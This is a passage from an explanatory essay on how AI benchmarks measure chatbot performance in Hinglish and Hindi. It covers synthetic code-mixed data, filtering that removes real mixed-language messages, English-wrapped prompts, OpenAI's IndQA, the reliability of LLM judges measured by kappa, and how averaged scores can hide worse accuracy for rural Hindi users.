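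The choice of English words differs too. *CHAI for LLMs* (2024), a project on translation into Hinglish, gave a model written rules, such as using English nouns with Hindi verbs and adding more English on technical subjects. The rules are sensible, but the student broke one by combining the English verb *count* with the Hindi *karna* ("to do") instead of using the Hindi verb *ginna*. A model that follows one set of rules writes every test item with the same habits, while people's habits vary.

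Synthetic text can also mix languages more evenly than what people type. The M-index measures this on a scale from 0 for a single language to 1 for equal shares of two. The synthetic datasets in *CodeMixBench*, which cover many language pairs, average 0.81, or about two words in one language for every word in the other. The loan request, with seven Hindi words and one English word, scores 0.28. The difference is smaller for how often the language changes from one word to the next. The datasets average 0.25 on this measure, and the loan request scores 0.29 because it changes language at two of its seven word boundaries.

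In real conversations that mix languages, many individual messages use only one. Most utterances in Das and Gambäck's English–Bengali chats were in a single language, and the Caribbean students mostly switched languages between messages rather than within them. A test made up of separate mixed-language questions can't show whether a chatbot can follow someone who asks a question in Hindi and follows up in English.

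Real messages also vary more in length. Winata and colleagues started from factual questions with short, checkable answers, while the prompts Khona collected in India were, on average, many times as long as the loan request. A chatbot might answer a short mixed-language question well but miss a Hinglish instruction below a long English document.

### What cleaning throws away

Researchers who build tests from real messages usually clean them first, which can remove mixed-language text. For FABLE, a test of how English quality affects answers, Zhou and colleagues used a language-detection program to label each sentence in a prompt. They kept the prompt only if every sentence got the same label with confidence above 0.6.

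This filter should remove "kal me movie dekhne ja raha hu. How are the reviews?", provided the program labels both sentences correctly. A single sentence that mixes languages can get through if the program assigns it to one of them with high confidence. The filter also removes ordinary requests in which someone pastes in an English email and asks in Chinese for help improving it. Zhou and colleagues had good reason to want single-language prompts, since they were going to translate the Chinese ones into English, but people who need help with an English email are among those the study is about.

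They also removed the shortest and longest 5% of prompts, then kept a random 30% of those under 30 tokens. The Hinglish loan request, at an estimated 14 tokens, would probably have been removed at one of these steps even if it had passed the language filter.

Filtering by script has similar effects. Doğruöz and colleagues describe two Hindi–English datasets whose creators kept only sentences in Latin letters. This filter would exclude the *COMI-LINGUA* sentence about getting to the office, because it has two English words in Devanagari. Doğruöz and colleagues also cite a study that divided one collection of speech into mixed and single-language parts. Speech recognition software that did well on one part did badly on the other, although the same people spoke in both.

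An easy remedy would be to publish how many messages each filter removes and test models on a sample of the removed messages. If models score much lower on these, the main result is too optimistic.

### English instructions around a Hindi question

Many multilingual tests put an English instruction around a question in another language. *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2024) argues that researchers shouldn't confuse two roles English can have in a test. It can be an interface, rather like a programming language, which researchers use because it raises scores. It can also be a natural language, when the test measures how well a model understands English among other languages.

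Researchers tested a model on news in 205 languages. Each prompt began with "The topic of the news", continued with a sentence in, say, Turkish, and ended with an English label such as "entertainment". In an exam for African languages, the questions were in the language being tested, but the instructions were in English and contained a grammatical mistake. A wrong answer in Amharic could therefore come from trouble with the English instructions, the mistake or the switch between scripts, as well as from not understanding Amharic.

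A program that counts words can wrongly classify an English instruction followed by a Hindi question as Hinglish. For example, "Answer this question in one sentence: Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" has a Code-Mixing Index of 43, compared with 12.5 for the Hinglish request.

Poelman and de Lhoneux acknowledge that someone who only needs a system to work may not care what it understands. English instructions are also realistic for some products, because developers often write a chatbot's hidden instructions in English while its users write in Hindi. But it is a mistake to present the resulting score as a measure of how well a model understands Hindi on its own. A person who knows only Hindi can't add the English instruction that raised the score.

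Poelman and de Lhoneux recommend writing the whole prompt in the language being tested, or in a natural mix of languages. Researchers could also run the same test with English instructions and compare the results to see how much of the score depends on those instructions.

### IndQA

Indian experts wrote the 2,278 questions in OpenAI's IndQA, which avoids translated exams and synthetic mixing. The 261 experts, who include journalists, linguists and a chess grandmaster, wrote in languages they speak at a native level and covered ten subjects, such as food, law and sport. OpenAI added Hinglish because it is so common in conversation.

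For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A model then checks the answer against the list. If an answer meets items worth 5 of 8 possible points, it scores 62.5%.

For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so a low score doesn't mean a model gets most everyday questions about India wrong. According to Adda247, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.1%, GPT-4o 20.3%, OpenAI's o3 28.1% and GPT-5 34.9%. These scores date from the test's launch in November 2025 and include none of today's leading models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched GPT-5, but OpenAI hadn't used it to select the questions, so the selection may have favoured Gemini.

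OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages because the questions differ, and the filter makes such comparisons even less informative. If OpenAI's models were worse in Hinglish than in Hindi, they would have failed easier Hinglish questions, and the filter would have kept those in the test. Scores would then be low in both languages, however large the real gap was. GPT-5's similar results in Hindi and Hinglish are therefore weak evidence that it handles them equally well.

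Every IndQA question has an English translation, so OpenAI could test models on both versions. The content would be the same, though the comparison would somewhat favor English because the models had already failed the original questions. IndQA would still not represent ordinary use, because the experts set out to write difficult questions about Indian culture.

Tests with more practical questions may follow. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was building tests on farming, law and other subjects with Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for language data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that seeks public input on AI. Experts from Digital Green and the legal nonprofit Adalat AI are also involved. Anthropic said it intended to publish the tests, but did not describe how it would write the questions or mark the answers. Digital Green has thousands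 of farmers' recordings from its advice service, so these tests could start from questions people have really asked.

### Whether AI judges can mark Hindi answers

Having people mark written answers is slow and expensive, so many tests use a language model as the judge. Researchers check the judge by comparing some of its decisions with people's. The percentage of matching decisions can be misleading, because two markers who approve nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if the markers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

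| What the judge decided about Hindi | Items people checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model refused a request | 320 | 95.6% | 0.91 |
| Whether translating a maths problem into English misled the model | 50 | 78% | 0.55 |
| Whether a model understood a patient's romanised message | 20 | 95% | 0.64 |

The refusal figures come from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the reviewers could see the judge's label, which may have encouraged them to agree with it. In Telugu, the reviewer rejected 68 of the 320 labels, each time because the judge had recorded a refusal when the reviewer thought the model had complied. This judge would make a model look more reluctant to help Telugu speakers than it was.

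The maths figures are from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, and the figures for patients' messages are from Khullar and colleagues. In the study of patients' messages, the judge and the human disagreed about one of the 20 messages. Their kappa of 0.64 is therefore possible only if they agreed that 18 messages had been understood and one had not. So the evidence that this judge can spot misunderstood romanised Hindi comes from only one or two messages.

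Larger checks give mixed results. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, GPT-4o's safety judgments agreed with people's at an average kappa of 0.63. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, GPT-5.1 labelled parts of medical consultations nearly as well in Hindi (agreement of 0.81) as in English (0.85), but the researchers checked only ten conversations per language. Human annotators also disagreed with each other at times, with a kappa of 0.68 for the Hindi consultations.

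Judging the quality of an answer is harder. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages that used Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure of agreement for more than two markers. Agreement averaged 0.49 when the judge picked the better of two answers, but only 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time. It was especially low in Bengali. The judge and the humans still ranked the models in much the same order. A judge can therefore be good enough to choose between two models but not to measure the gap between English and Bengali.

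A test can measure the accuracy gap between two languages only if its judge is equally strict in both. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in English and 84% in Hinglish, and the judge accepts every right answer. If the judge also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers in English and half of those in Hinglish, the model scores 92% in both, which hides the six-point gap. This is a realistic concern because Sheth and colleagues report that AI judges often give higher marks than people do, especially in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

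Exact matching, the usual alternative, can instead mark correct answers wrong. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), a test of questions about images, used a model to re-mark answers that exact matching had rejected. Average scores on one set of questions rose by about 12% in Hindi and 4% in English. The rise was larger in Hindi because more of the Hindi answers were right but worded or formatted differently, though a lenient judge could also account for some of the difference.

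None of these checks covers Hinglish answers specifically. OpenAI's announcement of IndQA gives no agreement figures for its judge, so it is unclear how reliable IndQA's Hinglish scores are.

### What a fairer test would need

A fair test should reflect what people type and compare languages on the same questions. Real messages in Hindi and English are about different things, so they don't allow an exact comparison. Asking the same questions in both languages does, but somebody has to write versions that no user sent.

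Researchers could collect real messages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, with permission, and have people from similar backgrounds rewrite each one in the other two, using their own keyboards and spellings. Originals should come from all three so that no language always has the advantage of being the original. Researchers should also keep whole conversations, because people switch languages between messages.

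Doğruöz and colleagues recommend describing how a dataset represents different places, kinds of speaker and levels of formality, and what its creators filtered out. For a chatbot test, readers could also use these details to see whose experience the average score reflects.

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time in English, 84% in Hinglish and 80% in Hindi. The table gives its average accuracy for two invented groups of users.

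| Group | Messages in English | In Hinglish | In Hindi | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban professionals | 70% | 25% | 5% | 88.0% |
| Rural users | 5% | 25% | 70% | 81.5% |

The chatbot is the same in both rows, but rural users get 18.5 wrong answers in 100, compared with 12 for urban professionals. A company that tested it only on the professionals' messages could truthfully report 88% accuracy, even though it would be less accurate for most rural users.

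Suppose an update raises accuracy in English to 94% and lowers it in Hindi to 78%. The professionals' average rises to 90.7%, while the rural average falls to 80.3%. If the company reports only the professionals' average, the update looks like a clear improvement. Reporting accuracy for the worst-served group alongside the average would show the drop in Hindi.

An overall score can barely change even when a model does much worse on a small group of questions. Only 19 of the 749 questions in the eye hospital's dataset were in Hindi, so if a model did 20 percentage points worse on those than on the rest, its overall score would be about half a point lower.

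Scores for small groups are also imprecise. With 100 Hindi questions and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5. If a test has many small groups, the lowest score may be partly due to chance, so researchers should publish the number of questions in each. They also have to decide what counts as a group. If they count Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi, as the census does, they may miss a lower score for Bhojpuri speakers than any they report.
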